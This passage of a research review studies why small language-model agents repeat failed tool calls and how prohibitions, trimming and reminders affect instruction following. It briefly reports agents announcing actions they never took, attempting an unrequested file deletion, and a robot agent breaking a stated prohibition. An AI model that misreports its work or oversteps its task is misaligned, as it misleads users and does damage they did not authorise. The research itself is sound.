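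Gumaan made the wrong calls by applying fixed rules to correct ones. A rule might drop a required argument, change `find_contact` to `find_contacts`, or replace the person being looked up with one who doesn't exist. Using each model's own mistakes would have mixed up the effects of model size and item difficulty, because larger models make fewer and harder mistakes.

A second environment, CodeRepair, uses short Python problems. One edit to a correct function makes it fail its tests, and the error message is the real output of the Python interpreter. Only three of the six models were tested on it.

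In ToolShed, the corrective gain was negative for every model:

| Model | Corrective gain (nats) | Gain per token | Surface-form term | Meaning term | Repeat probability, before → after | Exact greedy repeats after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | −1.21 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | −0.93 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | −0.94 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
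| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | −1.47 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | −0.92 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | −0.71 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | −17.4 | −1.03 | 14.5 | 2.8 | 0.06 → 0.54 | 19% |

A gain of −1.03 nats per token means that each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable. The gain was negative on at least 90% of items for every model, so the effect wasn't due to a few extreme items.

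On average, the surface-form term accounts for 83% of the effect. The rest comes from the error message, which in ToolShed made the failed call slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message has to name the tool and the argument again. Replacing a success message with an error message also did little to make a repeat less likely, and the reduction was clear only in SmolLM2-135M.

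Gumaan calculates the repeat probability in the table from only four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), scaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Agents can write countless other things, so 0.54 isn't the chance that an agent would repeat the failed call. The last column is closer to that chance, since it gives the share of items on which greedy decoding would write the failed call again, token for token. This share was zero for all six models before the failure. The 19% average afterward comes almost entirely from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never repeated the call exactly, although its probability had risen by many nats.

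This is possible because the damaged calls were very improbable at first. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so a call can gain 17 nats only if its probability started below about one in 24 million. The office agent's call in the invented example had a probability of 0.14 and could gain at most 2 nats, but a much smaller gain would be enough to make it the agent's next action. A large negative gain therefore indicates strong copying but doesn't measure the risk, which is greatest when the mistake was plausible from the start.

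In CodeRepair, where the actions are much longer, the average gain was −73.6 nats, again about −1 per token. Here the error message did push the models slightly away from the failed program, but copying had a much larger effect. For SmolLM2-360M, the surface-form term was 71.0 nats and the meaning term −0.7. The similar gain per token suggests that the effect isn't specific to ToolShed, where Gumaan wrote both the tools and the error messages.

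### Alternative explanations

The record of a failed call made both that call and the correct one more likely, but it raised the failed call more. The correct call gained 4.3 nats on average and the failed call gained 17.4, so the correct call lost about 13 nats relative to the failed one. If copying had raised all similar calls equally, the agent's choice wouldn't have changed.

The error message is also longer than the neutral one, and length alone could affect the probabilities. When Gumaan padded the neutral message to the same length, the surface-form term rose from 14.5 to 16.6 nats, so the difference in length can't be causing it.

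Other tests, run on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, changed one thing in the transcript at a time. The table shows how each change affected the log-probability of the failed call, compared with the ordinary record of the failure. Positive numbers mean the call was more likely to be repeated.

| Change to the transcript | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Error message cut to the name of the error type | −0.3 | −0.2 |
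| Error message expanded with the tool's signature and a hint | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Failed call placed before the earlier successful steps | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| Same call fails three times | +3.3 | +4.8 |
| A different wrong call fails instead | −15.7 | −11.7 |

The wording of the error hardly affected whether the failed call became more likely. Even the long version, which named the argument the model should have used, had no measurable effect. Clearer error messages may well help an agent that keeps repeating itself find the right call, but judging by this test, they won't do much to make the wrong one less likely.

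Quoting the failed call in the error message puts a second copy of it into the context. Gumaan reports an average increase of 0.7 nats and advises against the practice for small models. But almost all of that increase comes from SmolLM2-135M, and the change for Qwen2.5-0.5B was too small to distinguish from zero.

A second failure of the same call added more than 3 nats, despite a second error message. A third added much less. Xu and colleagues found that the effect of repeating a sentence levels off in the same way. Most of the increase came with the first failure, which is a reason to act on the first record of a failed call rather than wait until a loop is obvious.

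Moving the failure further back in the transcript lowered the call's log-probability by about 0.9 nats, out of a total effect of about 19 nats for these two models, so recency explains little of the effect. But the call was never far back in these short transcripts, so the result doesn't rule out the strong preference for recent tokens that Duan and colleagues found in much longer texts.

The last row is a placebo test, which checks whether the effect depends on which wrong call the transcript contained. It depended heavily on this: when a different call had failed, the log-probability of the original wrong call was 13.7 nats lower on average. The remaining effect is probably also copying, since the two wrong calls were damaged versions of the same correct call and shared most of their text.

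The effect also varied with the type of error. Read-only files gave the largest effects, between −30 and −52 nats, and arguments of the wrong type gave some of the smallest. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect for wrong types was −0.7, indistinguishable from zero. This is likely because the read-only calls contained a file path that appeared nowhere else in the context, so the model could copy an otherwise very unlikely string from the record, while a call with a wrong type reuses words from the task. Errors like the office agent's, where the contact doesn't exist, gave effects between −19 and −34 nats in the four models with results. But those calls used invented names, and "Dana" is already in the office agent's task, so its call would presumably start from a much higher probability and gain less from the record.

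### An agent that makes its own mistakes

Gumaan tested what happens when a model picks its own actions by having Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 ToolShed tasks under each of six harnesses, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. One harness kept the standard transcript. The other five added an instruction not to repeat failed calls, deleted the failed step, replaced the failed call with a description, banned that call at the decoder, or combined the description with the ban.

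With the standard transcript, the agent solved 42% of the tasks. Of its failed actions, 31% were exact repeats of an action that had already failed in the same run, and 29% of runs ended at the step limit with a repeated action. Sorting the arguments into a standard order before counting didn't change the repeat rate, so the count hadn't missed repeats whose arguments were in a different order. These figures are rough because there were only 24 tasks, and the 95% interval for the repeat rate is 15% to 47%.

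In the worst run, the agent correctly converted 88 kilometers to miles and then had to save the result in a file. It put the number inside a Python expression, `str(54.6806)`, which the harness couldn't parse. It wrote the same failing call in all five of its remaining steps and got an error message each time.

The same model would have repeated only 3% of the constructed calls in the earlier test. The two percentages measure different things, and a single loop adds several repeats to the 31%, but the gap probably has a more basic cause. Under greedy decoding, an agent's own failed call was already the most probable continuation when the agent made it. The task and the tool descriptions still make that call likely after the failure, and copying raises its probability further.

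Across the runs, 18% of the agent's actions were ordinary sentences where the harness required a tool call, such as an announcement that it had canceled a meeting when it hadn't. This was a more important weakness than repetition. Another 5% of actions were calls that a 32-token limit cut short, which was the fault of the experiment rather than the model.

### What might change with larger models

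Gumaan ran everything on a laptop without a graphics processor, so the largest model has 1.7 billion parameters. Within the SmolLM2 family, the gain shrank from −23.9 nats in the smallest model to −13.9 in the largest. The surface-form term fell by nearly half while the meaning term stayed at 2.2, so the larger model copied less but made no better use of the error message.

A line fitted to all six models, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches a gain of zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this estimate but rejects it. Leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point to between 20 and 79 billion, and all of these sizes are more than ten times larger than any model in the data. Copying might keep weakening at the same rate, or large models might start to give the error message more weight, but the data from these six models isn't enough to tell which.

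Greedy decoding is another limit, because an agent that samples may leave a loop at any step, or may enter one that a greedy agent would avoid.

The most capable models in *TIDE* hardly ever repeated a cycle, so on short tasks the error message or the training may already outweigh a strong model's tendency to copy earlier actions. But those results only count the actions taken, so they can miss a rise in the probability of repeating a failed call.

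## Why telling a model not to repeat itself works poorly

In Gumaan's tests, the record of a failed call raised that call's log-probability by 17.4 nats on average. A rule against repetition, like the office agent's "Never repeat a call that has failed", would have to lower the log-probability by as much just to return it to its level before the mistake. A rule that quotes the forbidden text might even make repetition more likely, because it adds another copy of that text to the context.

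Experiments on prohibitions partly support this argument. Naming a forbidden thing sometimes makes a language model more likely to write it. More often, the prohibition makes the model less likely to write it, but not by enough.

### What happens when a prompt names what it forbids

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), Castricato, Lile and colleagues told chatbots to avoid one topic and discuss a related one instead, such as British universities rather than American ones. They designed the test conversations to lead toward the forbidden topic, and in some of them the user asked about it directly.

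| Model | Mentioned the topic with no instruction | Mentioned it when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

In this work, only the smallest model mentioned the topic more often, by three percentage points, while GPT-4's mentions fell by more than half. Gumaan nevertheless cites the work as evidence that naming something makes a model more likely to produce it.

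The effect was much larger in image generators. In *Do not think about pink elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion to draw an abstract idea without a particular object, such as despair without a cat. The object appeared in 76% of the images. Few pictures of despair would otherwise contain a cat, so naming the object made it more likely to appear. But Stable Diffusion relies on a text encoder that represents "without a cat" much like "a cat", so it is a poor guide to how language models respond to prohibitions.

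Gumaan also cites *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, a 2025 study by Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues that tests whether models can tell what follows from a statement when a negation is added or removed. They found that larger models may handle negation better. However, the study tests only whether models understand negation, and a model could understand a prohibition and still break it.

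The most detailed measurements come from Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, who gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. For example, it had to complete "The capital of France is" without using "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the expected word when nothing forbade it. The violation rate under the prohibition roughly followed this curve:

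violation rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The estimated rate of violations is about 5% for a word the model would hardly ever have written without the prohibition and 45% for one it would always have written, though individual questions varied widely. So even for the most likely words, the prohibition worked more than half the time. This fits Vasileva's finding that models almost always avoid a single forbidden word, since a typical forbidden word isn't the obvious answer to the question.

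With greedy decoding, the model broke the rule on 624 questions. In 27% of these failures, the prohibition had raised the probability of the forbidden word, compared with 13% of the successes. In another 40% of failures, it had lowered the probability noticeably but not enough to prevent the word, and in the rest it had changed the probability little. Backfiring therefore accounts for a minority of failures, at least in this one model.

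An agent's failed call is more like "Paris" than like an arbitrary forbidden word, because the model was already likely to make that call before it appeared in the transcript. The agent has an advantage, though, because a better action usually exists, whereas Rana's questions have no other good one-word answer.

Newer models have trouble with negation too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in about 40% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Some of these answers may be reasonable guesses that the user had made a typo. In the open models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident of its original answer, much as Rana's curve would predict. Yoon and colleagues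 traced the repetition in these models to the attention heads that retrieve the original answer. The negation weakens these heads, but sometimes too little to stop the model from giving that answer.

Avoiding a word doesn't remove it from the model's internal processing either. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) could detect a forbidden concept in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B even when the model avoided writing it. Averaged over the whole prompt, the signal was nearly as strong as when the prompt mentioned the concept without forbidding it. This suggests that "do not mention knives" puts the concept of knives into the model's activations much as an ordinary mention would, and the model then has to keep it out of its output.

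### Gumaan's test of the instruction

Gumaan added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to repeat a failed call and to change the call before trying again. The added sentence never quotes the failed call, so it doesn't put another copy of the call in the context. Gumaan attributes the poor results to the difficulty of forbidding a string by naming it, but any weakness in this instruction must have another cause.

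In these two models, the instruction had practically no effect on the probability of repeating the constructed mistakes from the earlier tests. It changed the log-probability of a repeat by an average of +0.07 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.21. The change was +0.16 in SmolLM2-135M and −0.02 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Even at the low end of the interval, the instruction would make a repeat only 7% less probable (e^−0.07 ≈ 0.93), while the failure record had raised its log-probability by about 19 nats.

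The runs in which Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions are harder to interpret:

| Measure, over 24 tasks | Standard transcript | With the instruction | Paired difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 42% | 58% | +17 points (+4 to +33) |
| Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | 31% | 24% | −17 points (−44 to +12) |
| Runs that end in a loop | 29% | 17% | not given |
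| Tokens generated per run | 67 | 47 | not given |

The paired difference in repeats is larger than the gap between 31% and 24%, presumably because only tasks with a failed action under both harnesses can be paired. Its interval includes zero, so the runs don't establish whether the instruction reduces repetition. A real fall of 17 points would be a substantial improvement, but 24 tasks are too few to distinguish it from chance. Gumaan writes in one passage that exact repeats increased under the instruction, which contradicts the results in the table.

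The instruction was still worth including, because with it the agent solved 14 tasks instead of 10 and generated about 30% fewer tokens. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why, but suggests the instruction may have made the model more careful in general or less likely to give up early.

One run suggests the benefit may have little to do with repetition. In the unit-conversion task that had ended in five identical failed calls, the agent with the instruction made the same conversion, then tried to read a file that didn't exist, tried to delete it, and listed folders. It never repeated a failed call, but it didn't solve the task. Its behavior changed at the second step, before any call had failed, and under greedy decoding the instruction alone must have caused that. An unrelated sentence of similar length might also have changed what the agent did, and none of Gumaan's six harnesses tests for that.

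The attempted deletion also shows that an agent that obeys an instruction to try something else may do damage, when repeating a harmless call would only have wasted time.

### Other reasons the rule might fail

The model may not recognize its next action as a repeat of a failed one. Gumaan's models barely distinguished calls recorded as failures from calls recorded as successes, so a rule about failed calls can't have much effect on them, however the developer words it. Conditional rules are also difficult for stronger models, such as o1-mini in Qi and colleagues' benchmark.

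If agents don't recognize that they are repeating themselves, pointing it out when it happens should help. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) tried this in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* with ToolPulse, software that monitors a coding agent and adds a message when it detects a pattern such as repeated calls. In one example, an agent ran the same search three times, received a reminder and switched to running tests. Across three models and 90 bug-fixing tasks, agents made a substantive change after 62% to 91% of the valid interventions against longer unproductive sequences. Some would presumably have changed course anyway, and a message at the end of the transcript may work because it is recent rather than because it tells the agent something new. Agents with ToolPulse fixed about the same share of bugs as agents without it.

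Alternatively, the model may have the information it needs but still take the familiar action, which researchers call a knowing-doing gap. Castricato and colleagues saw something like it in the OpenHermes models, which sometimes answered a question about the forbidden topic, then apologized and explained that they weren't allowed to discuss it. Ramnauth and Scassellati detected a forbidden concept inside a model, but this is weaker evidence, since a model can represent a concept without representing that it is forbidden.

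Both cases involve conversation rather than tool use. A direct test for an agent would be to ask it whether a proposed call had already failed, then compare its answer with the call it made. If the agent correctly identified the repeat and made the call anyway, the problem couldn't be a failure to recognize the repeat. Gumaan didn't ask the models this question, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

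Habits learned in training may also outweigh the prompt. Castricato and colleagues trained the OpenHermes models on conversations that paired a reply about the forbidden topic with a corrected one. With the same instruction, mentions of the topic fell from 36% to 17% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 15% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Without the instruction, both models still mentioned the topic about a third of the time, so they had learned to follow the instruction rather than to avoid those topics in general.

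*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) describes an even larger improvement in a model that controls robots. The model's success rate on instructions containing a negation rose from 2.6% to 88.5%, although the method added new layers and trained them. These results count against Hwang and colleagues' view that attention-based models are inherently unable to process negation. They also suggest that much of the weakness in Castricato and colleagues' models came from a lack of suitable training. An agent's repetition may be harder to train away, because the forbidden call changes from step to step and the agent still needs to copy names and file paths exactly.

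### Saying what to do instead

If a prohibition is weak partly because it puts the unwanted text into the context, an instruction that names the wanted behavior instead might work better. In Hwang and colleagues' image tests, naming another object to draw instead raised the share of images without the forbidden object from 24% to 48%. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The models played users with a persona such as "frugal" or "flamboyant", and the persona also influenced their answers to unrelated questions, such as how spicy they liked their food. Instructions that gave a default for those answers reduced this influence more than instructions that only forbade it.

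Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison for agents in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*. They added one rule to the project instructions for 86 coding tasks, requiring a particular comment on every Python function that the agent added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
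|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the comment to every function | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| If you add or change a function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Never add or change a function without the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

For Claude Sonnet 5, the prohibition cut compliance by 54 percentage points compared with the direct request. For Claude Opus 5, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. Both models complied less with the conditional wording than with the direct one, which is relevant because a rule that applies only to failed calls is conditional. But Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each kind, and their prohibition used "never … without", which is more roundabout than "never repeat".

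In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for answers of an exact length, changing only the wording of the request. The models succeeded 49.5% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% when told "Do not use more or fewer than N words", and 28.9% when told "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Yet "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain request, at 50.1%, despite its double negative.

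A second test, on nine of the models, compared two positive wordings. The plain request succeeded 54.9% of the time, but "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" succeeded only 36.7% of the time, almost as low as the "avoid" version at 33.8%. So negation can't be the whole explanation. The wordings that did well in these two tests all contain the phrase "exactly N words", with or without a negation around it. Stating the wanted result in a compact, familiar form may matter more than avoiding the word "not", although Zhan and colleagues didn't test this directly.

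These comparisons are only indirect evidence about repeated actions, because they concern images, personas, code comments and word counts. Repetition is also harder to correct with a positive instruction than these cases are. A developer can ask for eight words, but usually doesn't know in advance which call an agent should make instead of repeating a failed one. Gumaan's instruction already had a positive half, "change the call", but it left the model to work out what to change.

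For the office agent, the instruction "Look up contacts by the full name given in the task" would be more specific and would not put a failed call into the context. It would help with the failed search for "Dana", but not with a read-only file or a badly formatted date. Offering a choice, such as "use `find_contact` with the full name or read the team list", has the same limitation, because someone has to know which options make sense after this error.

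## What happens when surplus text is removed or the instruction is restated

A developer can change the text around an instruction instead of rewording it. One option is to remove material the next step doesn't need, such as descriptions of tools unrelated to the task. Another is to repeat the instruction near the end of the context, just before the model writes. Both leave the record of earlier actions in place.

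### Competition for attention

The usual argument for doing this concerns the weights that attention heads assign to tokens. A head computes them from a score for each token:

weight of token i = e^(score i) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + … + e^(score n))

Attention weights add up to 1, so every added token leaves less weight for the others. If all scores were equal, a 20-token rule would get 0.76% of the weight in a context of 2,639 tokens and 0.16% in one of 12,623. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives the general result that, under uniform attention, the prompt's share shrinks in inverse proportion to context length.

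Scores are not equal in practice, so the kind of text can matter more than the amount. Suppose, using invented scores, that an attention head is matching one token of the rule. If 10,000 other tokens each score 12 points lower, the rule token keeps 94% of the weight, because 10,000 × e^−12 is only about 0.06. If just 100 other tokens each score 3 points lower, it keeps 17%, because 100 × e^−3 is about 5. On this account, a long, irrelevant log file does little harm and a short passage that resembles or conflicts with the rule does a lot, so deleting the passage should help more than deleting the log.

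Researchers disagree about whether length alone hurts performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment that masked all the distracting text, so that the model could not attend to it but the relevant text kept its distant position. Llama and Mistral models still did worse as the masked stretch grew, with drops that reached at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. These drops may not be due to length alone, because *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) shows that masking itself does damage. In a retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, neutral filler did not reduce accuracy while it was visible, but masking the same filler reduced it by 46 percentage points, probably because masking leaves long gaps between positions, which models never encounter in training. Visible filler can also do harm, as when 4,096 tokens of blank space cut a small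 Qwen model's score on a knowledge test from 59% to 36%.

An experiment by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov reviews, also supports the competition explanation. A model read a stream of updates to named values and had to report the latest value of each. With input length held fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two names to below 5% with 46.

All of these tests concern finding facts or answering questions, and the evidence about attention is more limited for instructions. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) attributes weakening adherence to the system prompt to a decay in the attention the prompt receives, and proposes artificially increasing that attention inside the model. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a reasoning procedure worked in a 10-line prompt but failed in a 60-line one, and the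 paper suggests this was because it competed with blunter demands around it, such as a 30-word limit. Attention weights are also an unreliable guide to what influences a model, because some tokens attract a lot of weight without carrying any content from the prompt, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* points out.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input got longer, even on simple tasks.

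### Twenty tools the agent doesn't need

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports the most direct test of surplus text in an agent. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session with three tools and simulated results. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. The user asked for a detailed incident report after some investigation, at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checked the report against the rules by matching strings. The test had 4,416 runs, about 30 for each combination of model, turn and tool list.

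Three of the rules required beginning with "STATUS:", ending with a fixed audit marker, and including the incident number. Five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person, and the word "however".

In half of the main comparison, the harness also loaded descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools that the task didn't need. This raised the average context at turn 5 from 2,639 tokens to 12,623. Gamage recorded results for each rule in four models, and the table shows how often they followed the rule against bullet points.

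| Model | Surplus tools | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | none | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20 | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | none | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 20 | 10% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 3% | 7% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | none | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
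| Nemotron Super 120B | 20 | 43% | 37% | 40% | 23% | 33% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% |

Removing the surplus tools raised Qwen 3.5's compliance at turn 5 from 10% to 60%, but the benefit had nearly gone by turn 25. Mistral Large 3 may have benefited at turn 5 but not later. With 30 runs per cell, gaps of less than about 25 points can easily be due to chance. Gamage's best-known result, Mistral's fall from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, comes from runs without surplus tools. Trimming the tool list therefore did not stop that decline, which must have come from the conversation itself.

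Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5 included the incident number in 100% of reports at every depth. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay over a conversation while requirements persist, but this is too simple to fit the results for the other rules. All four models obeyed the prohibitions on headers, the first person and "however" at least 87% of the time at every depth, and Qwen 3.5 ended only 17% to 47% of its reports with the required audit marker.

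Compliance declined badly for only two prohibitions, the one on bullet points in three models and the one on code blocks in Mistral Large 3. A model would naturally use both in a long technical report. Rana found something similar with single words, where a prohibition failed most often when the model had been likely to write the forbidden word anyway.

The model may keep including the incident number because it can copy the number from its earlier answers in the transcript, regardless of its attention to the policy file. Avoiding a bullet point leaves nothing comparable to copy, while a single lapse leaves a bulleted list that the model can imitate later. Gamage considers dwindling attention the main cause of the decline but leaves open whether the model keeps including required strings by copying them. Gamage argues that copying isn't the full explanation because some required strings were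 unreliable even at turn 5. That isn't decisive, because a model that leaves out the marker at the start can copy those answers too.

To separate length from content, Gamage replaced the cloud tools with 20 equally elaborate monitoring tools with descriptions unrelated to cloud operations. These were somewhat longer than the originals but increased violations much less. Length explained 38% of the cloud tools' effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of their effect on Llama 3.3 70B. That fits the competition account, but Gamage ran this control on only those two models, neither of which is in the table. A regression across the runs instead suggests that length matters, since the number of tokens predicted violations and the number of turns did not.

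### Decline over a conversation

Models also follow instructions less reliably as ordinary conversations go on, even without surplus tools. Early benchmarks showed this decline but did not separate it from the effect of adding requirements. Multi-IF, a 2024 benchmark that Kutomanov describes, adds one requirement at each of three turns, and o1-preview's score fell from 0.877 to 0.707. Some of that drop must come from having three requirements to meet instead of one.

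In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. They simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, with constraints that real users had given to chatbots, such as a word limit or a ban on pronouns. Across 11 models, accuracy fell from the first turn to the last by an average of 26% with one constraint, 38% with three constraints given together, and 63% with three given one after another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with one constraint but 40% when constraints accumulated. A language model judged the answers, and in a check it wrongly rejected about one in nine answers that followed the constraint, so the absolute scores are probably a little low.

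In some conversations, the user replaced the constraint with a new one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, when the transcript contained 40 answers written for earlier constraints. So a long transcript doesn't prevent a model from following a recent instruction. After each replacement, however, accuracy usually fell faster than it had after the first turn.

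This suggests that reminders may help, though repeating an old instruction isn't quite the same as giving a new one. When an instruction is repeated, the transcript may already contain answers that break it.

### Repeating the instruction

*MMMT-IF* (2024) tested whether restating instructions helps. In conversations about images, users scattered requirements for the answer's form, such as its length or the first letter of each sentence, over up to 20 turns. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 81% of the requirements in force at turn 1 and 64% at turn 20. When the researchers also listed all the requirements at the end of the input, the share met rose by an average of 22.3 points. Part of the difficulty was therefore finding the requirements. The list may have helped partly by collecting them in one place, which repeating a single rule would not do.

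*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) gave models extra tasks in a single message instead of a long conversation. Each message combined a prompt from IFEval, the benchmark that uses programs to check whether answers follow rules, with other tasks such as arithmetic problems. The figures are the share of answers that kept the formatting rule.

| Model | No extra task | Five arithmetic problems added | Five problems, with label and reminder |
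|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86% | 67% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 70% | 98% |

The version with the reminder brought compliance to between 90% and 100% for all six kinds of extra work. The reminder only referred to "ALL of my formatting instructions above" without repeating them. It shouldn't be credited with the whole result, because the same version also put a capitalized label in front of the rule and dropped the writing task that the rule had originally belonged to. Dropping that task left the model with less to do, which may be why compliance was often higher than with no extra task at all.

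Extra work mostly reduced compliance with rules about the end or the overall structure of an answer. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, as did Llama-3.3-70B's compliance with a rule to answer in JSON. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. These figures come from six prompts per rule, but they agree with Gamage's finding that Qwen 3.5 always wrote the required opening and usually omitted the required ending. They are also evidence against the general claim that models break prohibitions more easily than other instructions. A ban on commas or a particular word is a small, constant restriction, whereas a ban on bulleted lists rules out the obvious layout for an incident report.

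Reminding models of a formatting rule may make them worse at the task itself. The three models scored 6 to 10 points lower on multiple-choice questions with a prominently labeled formatting rule and a reminder than with no formatting rule. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the rule.

In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed the same instruction 26% of the time when it appeared in a tool description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated it. The content of the instruction explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did. If a reminder doesn't work, the instruction may therefore be one the model is unlikely to follow, wherever it appears.

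Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before compliance drops below 50%, or every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. No experimental condition included a reminder, so these intervals are untested. Seven turns would also be too late for an agent with many tools, because Qwen 3.5 with the surplus tools was already breaking the bullet-point rule in 90% of runs at turn 5.

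Sometimes the model repeats the rule and still breaks it. In *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents controlled a robot arm that was not allowed to touch a certain obstacle. With GPT-6 Astra and a library of stored skills, the arm avoided the obstacle in only 34% of attempts, although the prompt forbade touching it and the agent's reasoning mentioned it. The agent tended to reuse a stored movement learned in scenes without obstacles. Another reminder would probably have changed little, because the agent had apparently already noticed the instruction.

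### Where trimming makes no difference

Shortening the instruction file did not make Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow a rule more often in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), which tested the common advice to developers to keep such files short. The study ran 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, using a rule that every new or changed function must begin with a particular comment. The file containing the rule was 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines long, and Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 60%, 65%, 68% and 64% of functions respectively. The shortest file did slightly worse than the rest, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

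Moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom had no detectable effect either, nor did adding a second file that contradicted it. The statistical analysis found positive evidence that length and contradiction had no effect, but for position it could rule out only differences larger than about six points. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) similarly found no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list of ten and how often models followed it, even though models retrieving facts from a long text often miss those in the middle.

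McMillan's and Gamage's results are more compatible than they may seem. A 500-line file is presumably a small part of what a coding agent reads once it has opened a project's source code, whereas the 20 tool descriptions made the context nearly five times as long. The extra lines in the file were also ordinary project guidance, which gave the agent no reason to leave out the comment.

The amount of code the agent had already written mattered more. With each further function, the odds that it would add the comment fell by 5.6% on average. An agent that starts at 75% would be at about 57% by its fifteenth function. The pattern varied a lot by task. Compliance didn't decline steadily when the agent added a login system, but when it built an analytics dashboard, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onward. McMillan noticed the overall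 trend while analyzing the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs confirming. If it holds up, a reminder would be most useful in the middle of the work, and a shorter file at the start won't substitute for it.

Another study suggests that shortening a prompt can make models follow instructions less well. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, asked nine models to explain concepts such as photosynthesis in exactly 35 words, with prompts shortened from about 135 words to as few as two. Models kept to the limit least well when prompts were about 27 words long, scoring 6.5 out of 10, compared with about 8 for the longest and shortest prompts.

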